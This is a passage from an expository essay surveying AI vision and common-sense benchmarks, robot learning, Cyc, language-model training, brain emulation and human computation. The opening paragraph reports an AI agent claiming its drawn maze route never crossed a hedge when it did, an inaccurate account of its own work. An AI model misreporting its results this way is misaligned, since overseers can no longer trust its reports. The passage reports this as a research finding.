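Zhang and colleagues also let three AI agents write and run their own image-processing programs. This raised the scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%, with each puzzle taking 12 to 15 minutes. In one hedge maze, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawing and reported that the route never crossed a hedge. Having a second component check the first, the usual remedy for unreliability, failed here because both had the same weakness.

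These models are no longer the newest. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about pictures. Each question was included only if three adults had independently answered it correctly within a minute. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but reached only 65.6%, even though a model got credit if any one of three attempts was right. It also scored highest on counting, with only 27.5%.

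One picture has a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". Four of the leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for a shout, on all three attempts, giving the word that belonged there instead of the letters on the page. The same four models said that a fox glancing to the left was looking at the viewer. Another question involves counting the rings that match a given colour. The correct answer is 106, and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. That question isn't easy for people either, since finishing within a minute would mean counting nearly two rings a second.

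The three tests differ so much mainly because their makers chose the questions in different ways.

| Test | How the researchers chose the questions | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Easy questions on which at least one of five models made a mistake in four tries | Right consistently across repeats and variants | 92.4% |
| HumanSightBench | Questions that three adults answered correctly, minus those that models had mastered | Right at least once in three tries | 65.6% |
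| ActiveVision | Computer-generated puzzles that need repeated looking | Exactly right on one try | 10.6% |

A question could be included in Humanity's First Exam if just one of the five models made a single mistake on it. One of the five was Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the best models may have answered many of the questions correctly. HumanSightBench is harder partly because its makers removed questions that models could already answer. They don't report which models they used or how high a score ruled a question out. ActiveVision's makers did not select puzzles by whether models failed them, so its very low scores reflect the kind of looking that the puzzles require. None of the three percentages estimates how often a model misreads a picture in everyday use.

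ActiveVision's results date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better. On the 25 line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 84%, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting scores rose less, from 10.7% to 27.5%. Given these gains, it would be rash to assume that these models can't learn to look at an image repeatedly.

For now, the models tend to fail on the same pictures. In an earlier round of testing, Su and colleagues found 461 questions, 16% of the total, that all eight models got wrong on all three attempts. A vote among those models could not have produced the right answer to any of them. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, scores like those in the final results would have left a few dozen such questions at most.

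### Common sense

The Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described in 2012, was for years a leading test of common sense. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy. If you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle what "it" means, so the reader has to know something about putting objects into containers.

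Early programs did little better than guessing. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 new problems of the same kind, and it answered about 90% of the original set correctly, not far below human accuracy.

This did not show that the model had common sense. Some of the schemas contained accidental clues, because one of the two answers was more likely to appear with the other words in the sentence. The format also makes the task easier, since both candidates appear in the sentence and the question points to the exact place where knowledge is missing, whereas in ordinary life the important fact is often one that nobody has mentioned.

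Later tests used trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes as involving space, time and social cues. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, the best score on SimpleBench's own leaderboard was 76.4%. A more recent summary by Tabbit gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Models have therefore closed the 42-point gap, but their three-point lead means little because the human average comes from only nine people answering 25 questions each.

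Many models failed a much simpler question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models this question ten times each, using software from Opper, a company that connects developers to AI models. Five models recommended driving every time and 33 never did. The reason given in most of the wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving once, because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

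Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have pressed a button without reading carefully. Even so, only seven of the 53 models did better than the people did.

The car wash question is a small example of McCarthy's qualification problem, because nobody tells the model that the car has to be at the car wash. A model that recommends driving may still not have inferred this, since it may favour driving whenever someone asks. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of situations that differ in one detail. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp changes the sensible choice from driving to walking, because a person can carry a lamp.

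Each situation offers a choice between a convenient action, such as walking, and a more cautious one, such as driving. The researchers measured how often a model chose the cautious action when the hidden condition applied (pA) and when it did not (pR). The difference between the two is the model's selectivity:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the hidden condition scores 0, even if it gets every question of the car wash type right by always choosing the cautious action.

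Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the condition applied, but also in 18% of cases where it was unnecessary. Its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was therefore 0.82. GPT-5.4's rates were 92% and 31%, which gives 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest at 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87, and the other nine models scored lower than the raters. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the situations.

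The models had most trouble when an object had to be at the destination, choosing correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of hidden condition. When someone wanted new tyres put on their car at a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using seven models that let researchers read off the exact probability of each word. Driving is the right answer at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. All seven models shifted gradually from walking towards driving as the distance grew, much as they did when the trip was to a coffee shop. The need for the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven, that amount was too small to change the answer at short distances, and they began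 to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The models usually have the knowledge they fail to use. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a strong model, so this figure doesn't measure how well models do in ordinary conversation. In 44% of the requests, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 noticed the flaw but helped anyway, and in only 27% it noticed the flaw and refused. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact on its own, models that had failed in this way could often supply it.

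Wu and colleagues found that short added instructions prevented many of these failures. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, of 0.04. Both results could be right, because every request in the first study contains a trap. An instruction that makes a model more suspicious will therefore raise its score, whether or not the model gets better at telling traps from sensible requests. Li and colleagues' paired test is the better guide for someone who wants a component with good judgement. Neither comparison included GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable, so these results don't show whether the newest models still make the mistake.

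GPT-6 Astra has done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test that measures how quickly a player works out the rules of an unfamiliar situation. The test is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. It came out in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), and GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it by September. The model scored up to 99.9%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That median comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not picked for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

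The score depended heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, only the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote carried over between requests, and its best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning. This modestly supports the idea behind the assembly claim, since the same component did much better when the system around it let it build on its earlier work.

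These games are still much simpler than a kitchen. Unlike the planning programs of the 1970s, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules for itself. That is a real advance, but each game is still a small, closed world with fixed mechanics and a definite goal, and ARC Prize itself says the test does not capture how open-ended the real world is.

### Handling objects

A robot policy is the program that decides how a robot moves next. It receives the latest camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints and usually an instruction such as "fold the shirt". It then produces a short series of commands, covering perhaps the next second, that specify how each joint should move and how far the gripper should open. The motors carry out some or all of these commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

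*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 438 articles and divided the field's recent history into phases. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers mostly added ready-made vision and language networks to robots whose movements engineers still programmed by hand. From about 2022, they began to train single networks, called vision-language-action models, that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Engineers typically start with a model that can already handle pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The network learns to predict the command that the person gave in each situation.

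These recordings are scarce. People have filled the web with text and photographs for other purposes, but almost all robot data has to be recorded deliberately. Recordings from one robot are also only partly useful for another with a different arm, gripper or camera. Psiris and colleagues list both problems among the main challenges of the field. Written advice doesn't make up for the shortage, because people seldom describe how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

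A shortage of data is especially harmful because small errors can grow. If the gripper ends up a centimetre from where a person would have put it, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, and the next command may be worse.

Touching things adds another difficulty. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters while a hand moves through empty air, but once a knife is pressing on a slice of bread, the same error can tear the bread or leave the butter unspread. A camera does not measure force, and the gripper often hides the point of contact. Sensors in the fingers can detect pressure and register that an object is slipping before the movement is large enough to see.

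With difficulties like these in mind, the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of household challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025. Its several events had bronze, silver and gold tasks, including using a key, turning a sock inside out and spreading peanut butter. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

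The American company Physical Intelligence attempted them three months later. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company trained its general robot model, π0.6, further on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. The robots completed the gold task in three of the five events. They went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. The other two gold tasks were impossible for the hardware. For instance, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot turned a sock inside out for silver instead.

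On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Most adults would succeed nearly every time. But someone outside the company chose the tasks because he expected existing methods to fail at them, so 52% is still impressive.

The company also trained a standard model that processes pictures and text, but has had no general training on robots, for the same tasks. That model never completed a task, and on average got 9% of the way through. Training that covered what a sock is and what "inside out" means was evidently of little use without broad training in moving things. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is largely a problem of missing data. The difference between success rates of 52% and zero is hard to attribute to bias, even though the company sells this approach and ran the experiment itself.

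Holson had expected robots to need force sensing to spread peanut butter and wipe glass, and hands with many fingers to handle keys and socks. "I was wrong on all those counts", he wrote, in remarks that appear in robotsandstartups's *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The robots managed with cameras and simple pincer grippers. Presumably the visible effects of force, such as butter spreading or a sock stretching, often give the policy enough information. But about half of the attempts failed, so a sense of touch might still improve reliability a lot.

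The 52% describes what the robots could do after hours of practice at each task, not how they cope with a house they have never seen. An earlier model from the same company, π0.5, was built to work in unfamiliar homes, and rayansmalik, in *Startups to Join*, puts its success rate there at about 80%. Only 2.4% of its training data came from mobile robots working in homes, so it must have applied a good deal of what it learned from other settings. The tasks and models were different, so the two figures don't show that working in an unfamiliar home is easier than handling keys and socks.

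In February 2026, a newer Physical Intelligence model ran a laundry robot at a real business, Sea Breeze Cleaners, and worked without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In a warehouse, the model packed 165 items an hour. The 92% is a share of working time, so it doesn't measure how well the robot did the laundry. Over an eight-hour shift, a person would have to help for about 38 minutes, so one attendant could perhaps look after several such robots.

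## Copying human ability instead of programming it

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated how much work it would take to write a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and guessed that this one would need about a billion. Sixty people working for fifty years would produce:

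60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

This assumes they never took a day off or threw anything away. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* recounts that Turing preferred to write a much smaller program that could learn as a child does, and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". AI researchers have since tried both methods extensively.

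### Writing common sense down

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Its staff wrote statements in a logical language so that a program could combine them. Lenat (1995) gives the example that nobody can eat while asleep. From this and a report that Ann is eating soup, a program can infer that Ann is awake. His other examples include that people's noses are usually visible but their hearts are not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

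Lenat pointed out that even children's encyclopedias leave such things out, because telling them to someone would be confusing or insulting. So the staff had to think of them themselves, since they couldn't copy them from books.

In 1986, Lenat said Cyc would need 350 person-years of work even to approach success. It took more than 2,000 person-years and produced over 25 million rules, according to an obituary on Dignity Memorial. The labour was about two-thirds of Turing's estimate. An essay on neonvagabond.xyz puts the cost at $200 million. By these figures, each person wrote an average of about 50 rules per working day, at about $8 per rule.

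Cyc became a real reasoning system. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company called Lucid bringing Cyc to market, and lists some of the facts Cyc contained, such as that nobody can throw an apple into space. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments, but it never reached that stage. He was still building it when he died in 2023.

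One problem is that everyday rules have exceptions. Some sleepwalkers eat, and a hospital patient may receive food through a tube while unconscious. Someone has to think of each exception and enter it too, which is the difficulty McCarthy described with the rowing boat. Cyc also contained facts rather than skills, so the rule about noses doesn't help a machine find a nose in a photograph.

### Learning from what people have written

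A language model learns many of the same facts without anyone entering them. Engineers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then give the model a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, the passage might be "She dropped the jam jar on the stone floor and went to fetch a", and the next word "broom".

At first, the numbers inside the network are random, so "broom" gets about the same probability as any other token, perhaps 1 in 50,000. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

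error = −ln(p)

The error is 10.8 for a probability of 1 in 50,000 and 1.6 for a probability of 1 in 5. The training program then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the network would have reduced the error, and changes each one a little in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The easiest improvements come from learning which words are common and which can follow "a". After that, the network can reduce its error only by using what the passage is about. Jam jars are usually glass, glass breaks on stone, and people sweep up broken glass. A network whose numbers somehow capture these facts will predict "broom" better than one that has learned only grammar.

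Learning from text gets around Lenat's difficulty. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but in millions of stories people wake up before they have breakfast. Writers leave common sense out because they expect readers to have it, but it still affects which words they choose. A language model can therefore learn facts that the text takes for granted, which Cyc's staff had to state one by one.

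A model trained only in this way continues documents, whether or not the continuation is useful. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a verifier accepts. The second step resembles Turing's rewards and punishments. But language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas Turing assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

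A network trained to predict human writing can learn a fact only as far as that fact changes what people write. Instructions for drying a glass contain the same words whether the fingers should press gently or hard, so a network can predict them perfectly without learning how hard to press. A network can also be misled by how often people mention something. Writers are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green or brown, because readers assume that bananas are yellow. Similarly, people often write that a short trip is worth walking but almost never that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, which may be why so many models recommended walking to the car wash.

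Predicting text is one case of a more general method, which is to train a model on records of people using an ability. The robot models in the previous section learned from recordings of people's movements in much the same way. Those recordings are scarce, but people can make them without having to put the skill into words.

### How human-like the result is

A language model is most like a human worker in that it takes instructions in ordinary language. Simon's children needed someone to spell out every step of the Logic Theorist. But a manager can ask a language model to check some invoices for anything odd, without defining "odd", and it will usually do something sensible.

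A language model's memory is very unlike a person's. The model holds more facts than anyone could learn, but the numbers inside it normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can't recall earlier sessions unless the surrounding software keeps notes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests how much such notes can matter.

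How fast AI models are compared with people varies greatly from task to task. According to Erdil, many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is 1,200 times as long. But on the ActiveVision puzzles, AI agents took more than twenty times as long as people and were much less accurate.

The greatest advantage of a trained model over a human worker is that it can be copied. A company can start a thousand copies from one file, while a thousand human accountants each have to go through school. However, the copies share the same weaknesses, so a second copy checking the first one's work may miss the same mistakes.

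Language models also make an unfamiliar pattern of errors. An employer can safely assume that a mathematician can count coffee mugs, but a language model that is good at mathematics may not be able to, so its user has to test it on each kind of job.

### Copying the brain itself

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model trained on somebody's diary with an emulation of the writer's brain. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. The emulation would either recall the memory or report that it couldn't, because it would reproduce the processes that cause the writer's behaviour.

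Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan for making such a copy in three stages.

1. **Scan.** Technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The roadmap calls for a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software lines up the images, follows each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how each one behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts and connections.
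3. **Simulate.** A computer repeatedly updates the state of every cell according to the signals reaching it. It also simulates a body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to perceive and act on.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. The programmers need to know how a nerve cell responds to its inputs, but not how billions of cells together recognise a face. If this is right, emulation avoids Polanyi's problem completely, since it copies even the skills that leave no trace in text. However, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers need some understanding of brain function to know which details to record and whether the copy works.

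Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that the brain has some level below which the details make no difference to behaviour. Similarly, a computer can run software written for an old games console without simulating the console's electric currents, because only the logical operations matter. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

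### How far brain mapping has got

Researchers have completed detailed wiring maps, called connectomes, only for small animals. The figures for mice and humans below come mainly from 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, first in 1986 | Some behaviours, with a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 (male) | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, with very simplified neurons |
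| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | Whole cortex, without learning |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 | Feasibility tests near full scale, with simplified neurons |

The map of the male fly, published in September 2026, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour even though AI did much of the reconstruction, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. But the cost per neuron is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6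 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, so even these figures may be too low for current methods. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that mapping a whole mouse brain with those methods would take decades or centuries.

A wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's map for 40 years, and the best simulations of its 302 neurons still reproduce only some of its behaviour. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how passing chemicals alter it. Researchers can measure these things in living animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each cell's individual signals. They expect mapping to keep improving, since microscopes can scan dead tissue slowly, but recording every cell in a living mammal's brain may remain impractical.

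Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In November 2025, a team in Japan and at Seattle's Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It ran 32 times slower than a real cortex, according to GeekWire. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than a scan of one mouse. The simulation also could not rewire itself the way a brain does when it learns.

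In March 2026, the chief executive of the American startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly worked. A model of about 140,000 neurons received signals from the virtual body every 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons selected an action such as "turn" or "groom". Separate programs, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, then controlled the legs. The brain model had almost no capacity to learn, and the company had chosen by hand how its outputs should affect the body.

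*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that three simple rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton's team made a similar point by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly and training the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

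Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a better test, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training, since the simulated body could not supply that memory. Until an emulated fly passes a test of this kind, forecasts for larger brains deserve caution. *NeuroAI and Beyond (2026)* considers a coarse digital twin of a mouse brain feasible within five years and one of a primate's wiring within ten, but a coarse model could leave out what makes one animal's skills different from another's.

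### What copies and speed would allow

An emulated expert would be a convenient component because it would keep the original's professional judgement, and its owner could copy it already trained. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy in which most workers are copies of a few hundred very productive people, typically running about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Many copies exist only to do one task lasting a few hours, then end or retire and run more slowly.

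Suppose that a computer can run 1,000 emulations of a chemist at normal speed. The owner could instead run ten copies at 100 times normal speed, or one copy at 1,000 times. Each arrangement provides 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year. Now suppose that a project needs 1,000 years of thinking in total, including a chain of steps that takes ten years because each one depends on the last. With N copies running at speed s, the project takes at least as long as the larger of these two figures:

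1,000 ÷ (N × s) years for the total work

10 ÷ s years for the chain

A thousand copies at normal speed need at least ten years because of the chain. Ten copies at 100 times normal speed, or one copy at 1,000 times, could finish in one year. The single copy needs less computer memory, but ten copies could follow different ideas or check one another's work. None of these arrangements would speed up a chemical reaction, so a project that also needs three years of laboratory work still takes at least three years.

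Copying could also make an organisation easier to run. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If a copy doesn't mind being deleted after an afternoon's work because its relatives will continue their shared project, it is cheap to employ and has little reason to cheat them. Such a group, which Shulman calls a superorganism, could avoid many of the conflicts that weaken companies, but its unity would also make it more dangerous if its aims went against human values. If the copies are conscious, deleting them may be seriously wrong, even if they agreed to it.

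A thousand copies of one chemist start with the same education and blind spots. They become more varied as they gain different experiences, but nobody knows how to merge what they learn back into one mind. Large gains in speed are therefore more certain than similar gains in variety.

### How much detail, and what might come first

The computer in the example may be far too slow, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Most participants in a 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap expected the level needed to fall between a model of which neurons fire and when, and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of each cell. The roadmap's estimates are 1e18 operations a second for the first and 1e25 for the second, which is ten million times as many. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain, partly because an emulation has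 to imitate the brain's own parts, even if a computer does that inefficiently.

Suppose the computer performs 1e21 operations a second. If the simplest of these models is enough, it can run all 1,000 chemists. If an emulation also has to track the electrical state of each part of each cell, which the roadmap estimates takes 1e22 operations a second, the computer can run one chemist at a tenth of normal speed. If the emulation has to include the chemistry too, the computer needs nearly three hours to simulate one second of the chemist's thought.

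In the discussion under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one participant is optimistic about rough copies of brains because artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to cope with far noisier conditions than a computer chip. Another replies that this tolerance applies to independent errors, which tend to cancel out, whereas an emulation that left out one kind of chemical signal would be wrong everywhere in the same way. A tiny dose of LSD can change how a whole brain behaves. The second argument seems stronger, since researchers have the worm's full wiring and still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour.

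Partial knowledge of the brain could also lead to a different kind of AI before anyone completes an emulation. If neuroscientists discovered the rule by which the cortex adjusts its connections as it learns, AI developers could use it to train an artificial network on ordinary data. They would not need to map the trillions of connections required to emulate a particular person. If Erdil is right that the brain's learning methods are better than a computer's for perception and movement, the rule would help most in those areas, where machines are weakest. The resulting system would learn like a brain but would not have any particular person's memories, character or values. Some people hope emulation would make a machine's values easier to align with human ones, but this system would not have that advantage.

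Nobody has found such a rule, and it may not be simple enough to use outside a brain. But emulation also carries a risk, which Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008, that AI based on little neuroscience will succeed first. By late 2026, the largest complete brain map was still a fly's, while models trained mostly on human text and images were already doing research mathematics. Brain mapping increasingly depends on AI to trace the cells, so advanced AI may well help build the first human emulation, if there ever is one.

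## Using people as the parts of a program

A program is a list of steps, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out any one of them. "Computer" was a job title before electronic machines existed. Turing explained digital computers in 1950 by comparing them to a clerk who follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. Enough clerks with enough time could therefore run any program. If a superintelligent program is possible, ordinary people could run it by hand and get the same answers, though very slowly.

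### A computer made of people

The Soviet physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov imagined such a group in his short story *The Game* (1961). A professor seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and gives them rules for passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The narrator has to pass on the first four digits of each number that arrives. The game ends after about four hours, and none of the players knows what it was for. The next day the professor explains that they acted as the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural, and translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them speaks Portuguese. One word came out garbled, apparently because a bored student had gone home early.

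The narrator handles about 75 numbers. If everyone else handled as many, the whole translation took roughly 105,000 steps.

A modern language model needs far more. Suppose it has 100 billion active parameters, which means that it uses 100 billion of its internal numbers to produce each token. It multiplies each of them by another number and adds the result to a running total, so one token takes about 100 billion multiply-and-add steps, or about a million stadium games. One person doing a step a minute would need 190,000 years. If all eight billion people alive shared the work at that rate, the time would be:

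100 billion ÷ 8 billion = 12.5 steps each, or 12.5 minutes

This estimate leaves out the time needed for communication. The model does its calculations in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose there are 100 layers, and it takes five minutes to get each layer's results to the people who need them. Communication then adds 500 minutes, so a token takes more than eight and a half hours. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, would take humanity nearly a year of working without sleep. Adding more people would shorten only the 12.5 minutes of calculation.

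### Whether the crowd would understand anything

Dneprov's professor concludes that machines can't think, because the mathematicians produced a translation without understanding it. One of them objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts either, since many neurons produce a thought together. The professor mocks the idea that "machine superthoughts" were floating above the stadium, and the objector sits down, but the mockery doesn't answer his objection. A whole can have abilities that none of its parts has, so we can't tell whether the crowd understood the translation just from the fact that no single mathematician did.

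In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle replaced the crowd with one man. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for answering questions in Chinese. He matches symbols to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, yet he doesn't understand a word. Many critics reply that Searle is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside his head, and still not know any Chinese.

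The philosopher Ned Block's *The China Brain* (1978) is about feeling rather than understanding. Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and one small rule. For example, if satellites overhead display the letter G and a citizen receives a certain signal, that citizen sends a certain output and changes the letter to M. Together they control an artificial body for an hour, and it behaves exactly as a particular person would. Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of the job it does, so on their view this system could be in pain. Block finds that absurd. He admits that grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either, but we know that brains can have feelings because we have brains. If the artificial body winces, a simpler explanation is that somebody designed the system to copy our behavior.

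Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), they put the minimum at 10^30,000,000, a one followed by 30 million zeros. The number is so large because each of Block's citizens handles one entry in a table that lists every combination of inner state and input. An eye with 100 million light receptors, each either on or off, can be in 2^100,000,000 different conditions, which is about the same number. Assembling the mind would be very difficult but not hopeless if people imitated neurons instead of table entries, because the 86 billion neurons in a brain come to only about eleven for each person alive.

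Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, and Block assumes that the body behaves like a person. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a crowd could qualify even if both philosophers are right. Their arguments still matter to whether it would be wrong to switch such a system off.

All the skill in the stadium was in the translation program, which the professor had to write first. The mathematicians did nothing that switches could not have done. The argument therefore shows that a superintelligence made of people is possible if a superintelligent program is, but it doesn't help programmers who don't have such a program.

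It also wastes the people. If just one of the 1,400 had spoken Portuguese, the professor could have had the translation in seconds.

### Calling a person like a function

In the 2000s, programmers began to ask people for judgements that were too hard to program. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn called this human computation. In his ESP Game, two strangers see the same picture online and score points when they type the same word. They can't communicate, so the easiest way to match is to type what the picture shows. Because the players recognize what is in the picture, the computer only has to check whether their words are identical.

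Other programmers hired people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where customers pay workers a few cents for tasks that usually take less than a minute. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) gave programmers a way to use these workers inside an ordinary program. One example program asks five people in turn what is fun to see in New York, showing each person the earlier suggestions. It then sorts the list with a standard sorting procedure, except that people vote on which item is better whenever the procedure has to compare two.

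Such a program may have to wait hours for answers, and a crash could waste money already spent. TurKit therefore stores every answer it has paid for. If the program stops, it restarts from the beginning and reuses the stored answers until it reaches where it left off.

Over a year, Little and colleagues bought 29,731 answers for $364.85, or about 1.2 cents each. The first answer to a one-cent task took an average of four minutes to arrive. That is much slower than a computer executes an instruction, but a person could be asked to decide which paragraph better describes a photograph, and no processor in 2010 had an instruction for that task.

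In one experiment, workers took turns deciphering a passage that the researchers had blurred until it was almost illegible. Each worker saw the previous guesses. The fourth version was mostly blanks, but the twelfth had only one wrong word. Little and colleagues noticed that a bad early guess can lead all the later workers astray.

### Find, fix, verify

Asking for a judgement is easier than asking for a piece of writing. Michael Bernstein and colleagues found this when they built a word processor that sends text to Mechanical Turk for editing, described in *Soylent* (2010). About 30% of what workers produced on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, such as one who was asked to reword a phrase and replaced "dominant" with ten alternatives, leaving them all in the sentence.

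The team solved this by dividing each job into three stages and giving each stage to different people. To shorten a paragraph, the program first asks ten workers to mark passages that could be shorter, and keeps those that at least two marked. It then shows each passage to five new workers, who can edit only that passage. Finally, another five workers, none of whom wrote a rewrite, vote to remove rewrites that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Finding is a separate stage because a lazy worker who is free to choose what to fix will always choose the easiest thing.

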